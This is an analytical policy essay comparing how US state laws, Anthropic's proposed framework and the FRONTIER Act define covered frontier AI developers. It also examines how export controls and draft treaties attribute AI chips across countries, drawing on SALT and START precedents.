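A measure of AI revenue excludes a conglomerate's unrelated businesses, such as groceries or washing machines, but someone has to decide how much of the remaining income came from AI. A search company that places advertisements beside answers written by a model could plausibly attribute almost none of the advertising income to AI, or almost all of it. A company that gives its assistant away to sell more phones may report no AI revenue.

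Research spending covers both of those companies better, since each has to pay for its researchers and chips. It works less well when a government supplies the chips and electricity. A state-backed developer might report $400 million in spending while using another $800 million worth of free computing. A regulator could value the free computing at market prices, but a foreign government has little reason to provide the records.

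Total compute spending leaves out salaries, so it is a closer measure of what a developer can physically do. But it also excludes donated chips, just as it excludes chips a government provides free, so a non-profit could train a large model while spending very little. It does include the cost of serving customers, so a company with a popular, harmless chatbot may look like a major developer.

Whether a developer passes a spending threshold can also depend on when its costs are counted. A developer that buys $3 billion of chips spends that cash in one year, but if its accountants spread the cost over four years, the purchase appears as $750 million a year and stays below a $1 billion annual threshold. A statute has to specify whether the threshold applies to cash spending or annual depreciation.

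In a later proposal, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball uses different measures for different duties. Annual research spending determines which developers must disclose how they handle frontier safety. The number of users determines which must publish a document describing how their models are meant to behave, with the threshold set at an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States over twelve months. Tying the second duty to user numbers is sensible because a model's intended behaviour matters more when more people talk to it, whatever the model cost.

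### Compute, then revenue, in the state laws

California, New York and Illinois use compute to decide which companies are frontier developers, and revenue to decide which of those have the heavier duties. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a frontier developer in California is "large" if it had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York uses the same figure. A company has no duties under any of the three laws unless it trains a model above 10^26 operations, regardless of its revenue.

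The second condition greatly affects a developer's obligations under the Illinois act. According to the National Law Review, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay fees from January 2027. From 2028 it must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The Review describes civil penalties for large frontier developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A laboratory without sales would therefore escape the audits and, by the Review's account, the fines.

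The $500 million figure came from political bargaining. According to an analysis by California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators raised the bill's threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who was covered, leaving only yearly advice from the Department of Technology. Nothing in that history suggests that a developer becomes more dangerous at $500 million than at $200 million, although the larger company can more easily afford an auditor.

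A test based on the previous calendar year also responds slowly to growth. If a developer earns $400 million in 2027 and $4 billion in 2028, it counts as large only from January 2029, perhaps a year after its models reached most of their users.

California may still change which companies its law covers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others on carrying out the law, lists this among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years.

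### Anthropic's framework and the start-ups

In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that federal duties apply to a developer of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually.

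The compute condition excludes few companies, mainly rich ones that only sell or apply other developers' models. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's rate, so a company that spends $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI will almost certainly have passed the compute threshold. In the state laws, by contrast, the compute threshold is the harder condition to meet, and revenue only distinguishes among the companies that have met it.

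Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* cites a Politico report of 16 October that the company had been showing the draft to members of Congress. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and submit to periodic reviews by registered evaluators. It would also let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

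A day later David Sacks, an investor who has served as President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the 10^25 threshold on X. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. He acknowledged that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. The article's summary goes further and warns about start-ups far below the 10^25 scale, which a 10^25 threshold could not reach.

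If 10^25 FLOP were the only condition, Sacks would have a strong case. Many venture-backed companies can afford a $7 million training run, and the price is likely to fall. Regular outside evaluation could easily cost such a company more than training the model did.

Under the June framework, the objection that a 10^25 threshold would burden start-ups mostly fails. A start-up with $60 million in AI revenue and a $200 million research budget isn't covered at 10^25, so raising the threshold to 10^26 would make no difference to it. The change would help only large companies that earn more than $500 million from AI, or spend more than $1 billion on research, and have no model above 10^26.

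The answer therefore depends on how the draft defines a covered developer, which public accounts leave in some doubt. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, which suggests that it keeps the revenue and research spending conditions. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes those conditions as part of the framework but doesn't say whether the bill repeats them. If the bill leaves them out, Sacks is right about its text.

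Even the framework gives some support for his word "eventually". As ordinary software companies add AI features, more of their sales will count as AI revenue, so more of them will pass $500 million. The framework also suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, because dangerous models may take less compute to train. If that threshold replaced only the 10^25 condition, small companies would stay exempt. If it replaced the money conditions too, the rules could cover a start-up with one very capable model, though there would then be a better reason to cover it.

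Most of the published criticism came from people who wanted a stronger bill. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the bill's enforcement was weak and that it would override state laws. He also reproduced a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answering what Cimino saw as the four main criticisms. None of the four concerned which companies the bill would cover.

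### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The main rival bill began as a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* reports that the draft covered developers with both a model above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no sales would therefore have had no duties under the draft.

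*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that the revised version became H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July 2026 with three sponsors from each party. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into tiers by compute, revenue and AI spending, with revenue and spending totalled over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Model | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
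|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | No condition | No condition |
| Large frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, developers in all three tiers must report on their models and on safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Very large developers, roughly five companies by the post's estimate, must retain a licensed outside organisation for continuing assessments.

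These figures are totals over 36 months, so the annual amounts are smaller. A total of $1 billion is about $333 million a year, a third of the annual figure in Anthropic's framework and the Carnegie paper. The revenue condition for a large developer is equivalent to less than $17 million a year.

The new bill only partly fixes the problem of the laboratory without revenue, though *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* credits it with fixing the problem. Such a laboratory now has the basic reporting duties, which is an improvement, but it still can't become a large frontier developer, because that requires more than $50 million in revenue as well as the spending. A laboratory could spend $10 billion and never need an audit if its revenue stayed below that threshold.

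The bill defines AI spending as costs paid or incurred for development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether the company records them at once or spreads them over several years. The developer that bought $3 billion of chips for training would pass $1 billion immediately, but the purchase would drop out of the sum after 36 months even if the chips were still running. Spending on serving customers doesn't count, so a company that uses the same chips for training and serving would have to divide their cost between the two. Spending on security and safety testing does count, but it could change the result only for a developer already close to a threshold.

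The Commerce Department official in charge could only raise the thresholds, although Restrepo describes them as adjustable. If a cheap model turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover its developer.

### Five developers under four rules

The following developers are invented. Their figures stay the same for three years, and each makes its model available in the EU. The laboratory offers a free preview.

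| Developer | Largest training run (FLOP) | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory without sales | 3 × 10^26 | None | None | $2 billion |
| Conglomerate | 1.5 × 10^26 | $80 billion | $200 million | $600 million |
| State-backed developer | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | $100 million | $400 million, plus $800 million of free computing |
| Non-profit | 1.1 × 10^26 | $600 million in gifts | None | $300 million |
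| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $60 million | $60 million | $200 million |

| Developer | EU systemic-risk presumption | State laws | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory without sales | Yes | Frontier | Covered | Frontier |
| Conglomerate | Yes | Large frontier | Not covered | Large frontier |
| State-backed developer | Yes | Frontier | Only if free computing counts | Large frontier |
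| Non-profit | Yes | Large frontier if gifts are revenue, otherwise frontier | Not covered | Frontier |
| Start-up | Yes | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Anthropic's framework covers the laboratory, which has the largest training run of the five, but not the conglomerate. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act cover both but give the heavier duties to the conglomerate, because it sells many things unrelated to AI.

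The non-profit's position under the state laws depends on whether "gross revenues" includes gifts. American charities normally report gifts as revenue, but a court might decide that the term, in a law about companies, means only income from business. If gifts count, a single donor could make the non-profit a large frontier developer for one year.

The EU rule has no revenue or research spending condition and covers all five developers, including the start-up. Any of them could still try to persuade the European Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, but this would cost the start-up more than an exemption written into the rule.

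Small changes in wording would change whether several of these companies are covered. If Anthropic's framework joined compute and money with "or" instead of "and", it would cover all five developers, along with companies that earn $500 million from AI without training anything. If it joined AI revenue and research spending with "and" instead of "or", it would no longer cover the laboratory, leaving none of the five covered. In the FRONTIER Act, replacing "and" with "or" between revenue and spending would make the laboratory a large frontier developer, and the non-profit too if gifts count.

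Joining the revenue and spending conditions with "and" also makes the rule easier to avoid, because a developer has to stay below only one threshold and can choose whichever is easier. It would make no sense for most companies to give up sales to avoid an audit, but a laboratory that plans to sell nothing until it has built something far more powerful would stay below the revenue threshold anyway. Outsiders know least about such a laboratory's models during this long private period. Legislators worried about such laboratories should let high research spending trigger the heavier duties regardless of revenue. Revenue could remain a second trigger for companies that spend less but have many customers.

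### Affiliates, joint ventures and spin-offs

A rule that measures a company counts only what falls within that company. For example, if a group spends $2.4 billion a year on AI research through three subsidiaries with budgets of $800 million each, every subsidiary falls below a $1 billion threshold when measured separately.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think developers could rarely avoid regulation by splitting into separate companies, because other areas of law have long dealt with this tactic. Courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owner, and bankruptcy judges can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law can treat several firms as one employer, and bank regulators look for common control. A sudden reorganisation would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier. They are probably right about crude splitting, although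 a regulator that had to rely on the courts might wait years for a decision.

A simpler remedy is to write affiliates into the definition. Illinois includes affiliates' revenue in a developer's total, and the FRONTIER Act does the same for revenue and spending. Ball's draft statute adds up users across affiliates under common control and across substantially similar products, so a company couldn't stay below 25 million users by offering one chatbot under three names. The scope provisions in Anthropic's framework don't mention affiliates, so any bill based on those provisions would need to add them.

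The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate omits direct control, which statutes normally include. It covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary" or is controlled by it in that way, and entities with a common controller. Read literally, the bill would count the revenue of a laboratory's grandparent company but not that of a parent that owned the laboratory outright. This is presumably a drafting error, and easy to correct.

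Joint ventures are harder because control may be unclear. If two companies with $40 billion in revenue each own half of a laboratory that earns $50 million, neither may control it alone. The laboratory might then be an ordinary frontier developer under the state laws, but if one of the companies owned 51%, it would be a large one. A cloud company with a 30% stake and a contract to supply all the chips could have more practical influence than either half-owner, yet its revenue would probably not be counted. Casper and colleagues' approach of treating formal partners as one developer would cover such arrangements, though it might also combine companies whose only tie is a long supply contract.

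Suppose the conglomerate in the table sells its AI division in December. In January the division belongs to a small company, but for most of the preceding calendar year it was affiliated with the much larger conglomerate. A statute should say whether former affiliates count for that year after a spin-off. It should also say how it treats a new company that receives a frontier model trained by another legal entity, since the usual definition of a frontier developer depends on having trained one.

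Counting affiliates can also include too much revenue. A start-up majority-owned by an industrial group may have the group's revenue attributed to it, even though the group never gave it more than $50 million. A developer owned by a government is arguably under common control with that government's oil company and railways. Their combined revenue would easily make the state-backed developer in the table a large one under the Illinois definition. That result may be reasonable, but it would depend on oil and railway revenue. Research spending is less affected by this problem because an oil company's sales don't count toward it.

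The FRONTIER Act combines affiliates' revenue and research spending, but not the computing operations they use. If one subsidiary pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and its sister company fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^25, the finished model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Neither subsidiary has used more than 10^26, so each could argue that it isn't a frontier developer. If that argument succeeded, the revenue and spending tests would never apply. Congress could prevent this by including affiliates in the definition of a frontier developer.

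## Whose total a chip belongs to when it is rented, allied or abroad

A company in one country can own an AI chip that is located in a second country and used by a customer from a third. A government that restricts exports, compares countries or negotiates a treaty has to decide whose total that chip belongs to. The hard cases are third-party holdings, meaning chips or computing capacity held by anyone other than the party whose total is being counted, such as a cloud provider, an ally or a foreign subsidiary.

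### Adding up unlike chips

Counting chips is simplest, but it gives a six-year-old chip the same weight as a new one. American export controls instead use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The older A100 performs 312 trillion and scores 4,992. A chip that does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both, so its maker can't raise the score by quoting the 8-bit speed.

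The main control applies to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), which puts the A100 just inside it. (Chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also qualify if they pack enough performance into a small area.)

A third method converts every chip into a common type, usually the H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses this unit in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The conversion still depends on which chip property one compares. Suppose country A has 100,000 A100s and country B has 40,000 H100s, and every chip has 80 gigabytes of memory.

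| Measure | Country A | Country B | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 40,000 | A |
| Total processing performance | 499 million | 633 million | B |
| H100-equivalents, by speed | 31,500 | 40,000 | B |
| H100-equivalents, by memory | 100,000 | 40,000 | A |

Country B could train a large model sooner, so speed is the better basis for most purposes. Scher and colleagues also consider memory less important than speed. But their treaty limits unmonitored clusters to the equivalent of 16 H100s in either speed or memory, because a group that trained one model across several small sites would need a lot of memory at each. Seventeen A100s would exceed the memory limit with only a third of the permitted speed, while it would take 51 to exceed the speed limit. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, had no memory test.

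None of these units measures how well the owner uses the chips. A country with poor networking or unreliable electricity could have the larger total and still train models more slowly.

### One cluster, four countries

Four attribution rules are in common use, sometimes in combination. A regulator can assign a chip to the country where it is located, the country of its owner, the country where the ultimate parent company is headquartered, or the country of its user.

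An American cloud company owns a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100s in the United Arab Emirates and rents all of it to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm. The cluster would count as Emirati by location, American by ownership, Singaporean by direct use, and Chinese by the headquarters of the customer's ultimate parent.

The table adds the cluster to hypothetical national holdings that are not in dispute: 900,000 H100s for the United States, 300,000 for China, 50,000 for the UAE and 20,000 for Singapore. The table's figures are in thousands.

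| Rule | United States | China | UAE | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 900 | 300 | 150 | 20 |
| Owner | 1,000 | 300 | 50 | 20 |
| Customer's ultimate parent | 900 | 400 | 50 | 20 |
| User | 900 | 300 | 50 | 120 |

The United States leads China by 3.3 to 1 if chips are counted by owner and by 2.25 to 1 if they are counted by the customer's parent company, with every chip in the same location in both counts. Under any single rule, the four countries' totals add up to 1.37 million, the number of chips that exist.

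The combined total is wrong when countries use different rules. American and Chinese officials worried about each other's countries would each count the cluster as the other's, so the same chips would strengthen both sides' case for building more. If each country's total were calculated under the rule that made it largest, the four totals would add up to 1.67 million. If each country reported its own total under the rule that made it smallest, they would add up to 1.27 million, and the Gulf cluster would not be counted at all.

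A headquarters rule also has to specify whose headquarters matter. This cluster would count toward the United States' total if the rule used the owner's headquarters, and toward China's if it used the customer's. If the cloud company held the chips through a local subsidiary, a rule based on the direct owner rather than its parent company would count them as Emirati.

A user rule must also specify a time period, since a customer can rent 100,000 chips for three months and then leave. An annual average would assign that customer 25,000 chips, while a count on a single day would assign it either all 100,000 or none.

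Each rule is based on a different kind of power over the cluster. The UAE could cut off the electricity or seize the machines. Washington could order the cloud company to drop its customer. Beijing could order the parent firm to hand over any model it had trained. Singapore probably has the least influence of the four, which is a good reason for a user rule to count the cluster toward the parent firm's country instead of the subsidiary's.

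### The Diffusion rule's national allowances

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the most ambitious chip count so far. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* required licences for advanced chips worldwide but relaxed the requirement for some countries and companies.

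The rule put countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies had almost unrestricted access. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out. BIS set national allocations for most of the rest, including the UAE. The standard allocation was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Each chip counted against the allocation of the country it entered, whatever the nationality of the customer who later rented time on it.

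A company that wanted more than the national allocation allowed could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad if its headquarters were in the United States or one of the 18 allies. With that authorisation, it could place up to a quarter of its AI computing power outside those 19 countries, but no more than 7% in any one of the others. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

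The Gulf cluster's 100,000 H100s come to about 1.58 billion TPP, twice the UAE's standard allocation. An American company with the general authorisation could have built it if the company held at least 1.43 million H100s worldwide, since 100,000 is 7% of that. A smaller American cloud company could not have, so the rule favoured the largest firms.

Small orders were exempt and did not count toward the national allocation. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP a year for each final recipient, or 1,700 H100s, in any number of shipments. Thirty unrelated buyers in one country could therefore have imported 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than the country's three-year allocation.

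The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS had drafted the rule without formally consulting the industry. SIA (2025) called the rule poorly calibrated and disputed the government's claim that it would leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected. The association's members sell the chips and had an obvious interest in fewer restrictions, but *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, also found the allocations hard to follow because of ambiguities in the methods and variables behind them.

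BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so nobody knows whether national allocations would have worked.

### What American controls count now

After the Diffusion rule's withdrawal, the United States counted chips by destination and by company headquarters. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters needed licences for about 40 countries, and for companies anywhere whose ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed the second requirement on 31 May 2026, after doubts about whether Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries had been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. Some officials denied that the rules had ever had a gap.

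Exports to China itself are counted differently. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. One condition is that a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. If US customers receive 400,000 of a particular chip, the seller can ship up to 200,000 to China and Macau. Chips in the Gulf cluster would not count toward either figure, even if a Chinese firm used all of them.

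Renting was the largest remaining omission, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could apparently still rent one in a third country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, added a rule based on who uses the chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to or for companies whose ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

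Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, which is about 758 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, a little under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Gulf cluster is 132 times the BIS threshold, so the American cloud company would need a licence to keep its customer. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

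BIS also requires a licence for all shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted, and it can add more countries. Companies with an American parent are exempt in those five countries as long as someone reports the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the UAE need a licence too, unless everyone in the transaction has prior approval.

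The United States now counts the same chip in several ways. This does little harm in export controls, because a licence requirement is a yes-or-no decision and nobody adds up the results. A cap on national totals could not combine the rules as freely, because it depends on adding up the chips.

The new rule's wording leaves some doubt about whether to count customers' computing together or separately. The preamble refers in one place to computing for "an entity" and in others to "companies". If 20 unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s in the same data centre, they use 31.6 million TPP in total, well over the threshold, but only 1.6 million each. BIS also describes its target as overseas data centres, which suggests that the rule does not cover a Chinese firm renting chips in Virginia, since nobody has exported them.

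Lawyers also dispute whether earlier export rules covered remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier BIS advice that export controls did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have extended its authority. It now maintains that a rule from October 2023 already covered chips exported to serve Chinese customers remotely, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If so, a data centre that relied on the earlier advice may have been breaking the law for three years. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claim contestable, and it is hard to reconcile with the earlier advice.

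### What the treaty drafts limit

Scher and colleagues' draft keeps the earlier version's ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and its limit of 10^23 FLOP for training an existing model further. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. In the earlier version, a run counted as approved if the international agency didn't respond within 30 days. Countries would have to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, place it in a monitored facility and update the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

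These limits need only a rule that counts chips where they are located. If the UAE joined, it would declare the Gulf cluster, and inspectors would check what ran there, regardless of who owned or rented the chips. Because the draft has no cap on a country's total, negotiators would not have to decide whether the cluster was American or Chinese. The lack of a cap avoids most of the double counting, but it would also let one country have ten times as many chips as another, ready for use if the agreement collapsed.

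Under the draft treaty, companies could keep running existing models in monitored facilities. The treaty's technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considered safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. Clusters within the 16-chip limit would need no monitoring, because few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and because inspectors would struggle to find smaller clusters.

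Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They regard two years as long enough to make a banned run impractical. But the limit for training an existing model further is 10^23 FLOP, which the same chips would reach in 73 days. Since developers have already published many powerful models, someone with a small unmonitored cluster could substantially change one within a few months.

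Consumer hardware makes the exemption harder to keep narrow. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285, so 48 of them match the speed of 16 H100s. Millions of homes have gaming cards, and a treaty that tracked every sale would intrude on many people who only want to play games. Scher and colleagues therefore define the limit by computing capacity, whatever the chips' intended purpose, and ask countries to make reasonable efforts to notice when someone gathers enough chips to exceed it. They also want to restrict research into better algorithms, partly because it could make ordinary home computers dangerous, and they doubt anyone could monitor those.

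Other drafts allow much larger clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found four with numerical thresholds. The four were Scher and colleagues' draft and proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The table converts limits on speed into H100s, counting each H100 as 989 trillion operations a second.

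| Proposal | Largest permitted training run (FLOP) | Largest permitted cluster | Monitoring or licensing begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | No limit if monitored | 10^22 FLOP or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None specified | None specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | About 10,000 H100s | 10^25 FLOP or about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | About 100,000 H100s | 10^25 FLOP or about 1,000 H100s |

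The Gulf cluster would be ten times the size allowed by Miotti and colleagues' proposal and just within Aguirre's limit. It could operate under Scher and colleagues' draft as long as inspectors were satisfied with its use.

### What inspectors could find

A location rule works only for chips that inspectors can locate, and so far researchers have been much better at tracing chips' owners than their locations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 78%, to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips, though Epoch AI looked only for large facilities.

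Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough and very high upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

Satellites can find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. The table lists Koopmanschap and Barten's findings alongside the time a facility would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for Scher and colleagues' ban, if its chips ran 16-bit operations at 40% utilisation.

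| H100s in the facility | What an outsider can see | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large water-cooling plant beside an unusually small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 293 days |

A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can still find most facilities of that size if nobody is hiding them. Electricity records help less with smaller facilities, since millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a site with 100 chips. If a government conceals the building, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

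The figure of 10,000 rests on one open study. Its image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones in its sample, but four is too few to establish where detection stops. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better than academics with satellite photographs, but they would need to detect sites about 100 times smaller to find a container that could break the 10^24 limit within ten months.

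New chips are easier to follow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track chips from these factories onward, so governments would have to search for hidden stock mainly when a treaty began. Their analysis leaves out consumer chips and the legal and commercial obstacles to inspection.

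### British and French submarines

Arms control negotiators had to decide whether to count allies' weapons, much as an AI governance regime must decide whether to count allies' chips. On 17 May 1972, nine days before SALT I was signed, the Soviet delegation formally stated that it would accept up to 50 missile submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies together. The Americans had 41 submarines with 656 launchers, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for Britain and France. The Soviet Union also claimed the right to add a corresponding number of submarines if the allies exceeded the number they already had or were building.

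A week later the American delegation replied that it did not accept the reasoning. The agreement limited only the two signatories, but it allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, which the Soviets had described in their statement as partial compensation.

The dispute came back in the 1980s, during talks on medium-range missiles. In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep only as many missiles in Europe as Britain and France had, which his government put at 162. The United States and its allies refused again, mainly because Britain and France controlled their own weapons. The Soviet Union eventually dropped the demand, and the 1987 treaty covered only American and Soviet missiles.

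China could make a similar argument about chips in Japan, Britain or the Gulf. It would be stronger than the Soviet argument in one respect, because an ally can lend computing power far more easily than it can lend a submarine. An American developer could rent chips in Norway today and have a finished model in the United States in three months, without moving the chips.

The American reply would also have some merit, because Norway's government might refuse to help, and Norwegian hospitals and universities need chips for their own work. Counting every allied chip as American would exaggerate American capacity, but counting none would make a cap easy to evade. A user rule is a reasonable compromise because it adds only the allied chips that American developers rent. It would miss idle chips that those developers could rent later, which was the Soviet delegation's worry.

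The Soviet proposal to tie one side's limit to its rival's allies is also less practical for chips than for submarines. Nine new submarines take years to build, and anyone can count them in that time, but a foreign company can rent out thousands of chips under a contract that nobody else sees.

### START's fixed numbers

Inspectors could not see from outside a missile how many warheads it carried, so Article III of the 1991 START treaty assigned each type of missile a fixed number. A deployed American Minuteman III counted as three warheads and a Trident II as eight, however many it actually carried. Inspectors could look under the nose cones of a few missiles each year to confirm that none carried more than its assigned number.

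The rules deliberately undercounted the weapons bombers could carry. The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, though each could be equipped to carry up to 20. The first 180 Soviet bombers of this kind counted as eight each, though each could carry 16. A bomber equipped only for bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Negotiators considered bombers less suitable for a surprise attack because they take hours to arrive and their commanders can recall them.

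Under START I, the United States could have had 3,000 cruise missiles on 150 bombers and counted only 1,500 toward the limit of 6,000 warheads. The total was useful for checking compliance, but it was not a true count of weapons. New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each missile but still counted each bomber as one warhead.

TPP works much like START's fixed numbers. An H100 counts as 15,824 whether it trains a weapon designer's model, answers everyday questions or sits idle, so an inspector needs to know only the type and number of chips. A chip treaty could also copy START's bomber discount, perhaps by giving a lower value to chips with slow connections to other chips, which are less suitable for large training runs. Countries would then have a reason to buy those chips and find better ways to combine them.

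The comparison between chips and missiles fails on ownership. Article V of START barred each side from basing its strategic weapons outside its own territory, so a missile was normally located in the country that owned and used it. (The treaty allowed existing cooperation with other countries, such as American sales of Trident missiles to Britain.) A similar ban for chips would require American cloud companies to close their foreign data centres, which neither they nor their customers would want.

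START covered at most 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers on each side, while the world has more than 20 million frontier AI chips. A chip can also serve a different customer every hour, and a model trained on it can be copied to a country with hardly any chips.

### Moving, renting and splitting up

The chip trade provides some of the best evidence that attribution rules change behaviour. As Washington tightened export controls on China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, according to a blog post in National Law Review. Data centres there could serve Chinese customers who couldn't buy the same chips at home. Some of the growth must have come from local demand and some from smuggling, so we can't tell from the figures how much was due to renting. The timing and the size of these economies still make it likely that renting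 had a large effect.

Counting chips by location encourages companies to put them elsewhere. If a treaty capped the chips on American soil at a million, an American developer could put the next 200,000 in an allied country outside the cap. If the treaty counted chips by owner instead, the developer could leave those 200,000 in the allied country, sell them to a local firm and rent them back. Counting them by the headquarters of the owner's ultimate parent would cover chips held by a subsidiary, but not chips sold to an independent firm. Only a rule that counts chips by user would cover the rented ones.

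BIS's exemption for companies with an American parent creates an incentive for foreign data-centre firms to sell themselves to American companies. A Malaysian firm needs a licence for its chips, but if an American company bought it, it could qualify for the exemption, which requires monthly reports according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The purchase might give Washington real influence over the firm, but it wouldn't change the risk of chips being stolen from the building.

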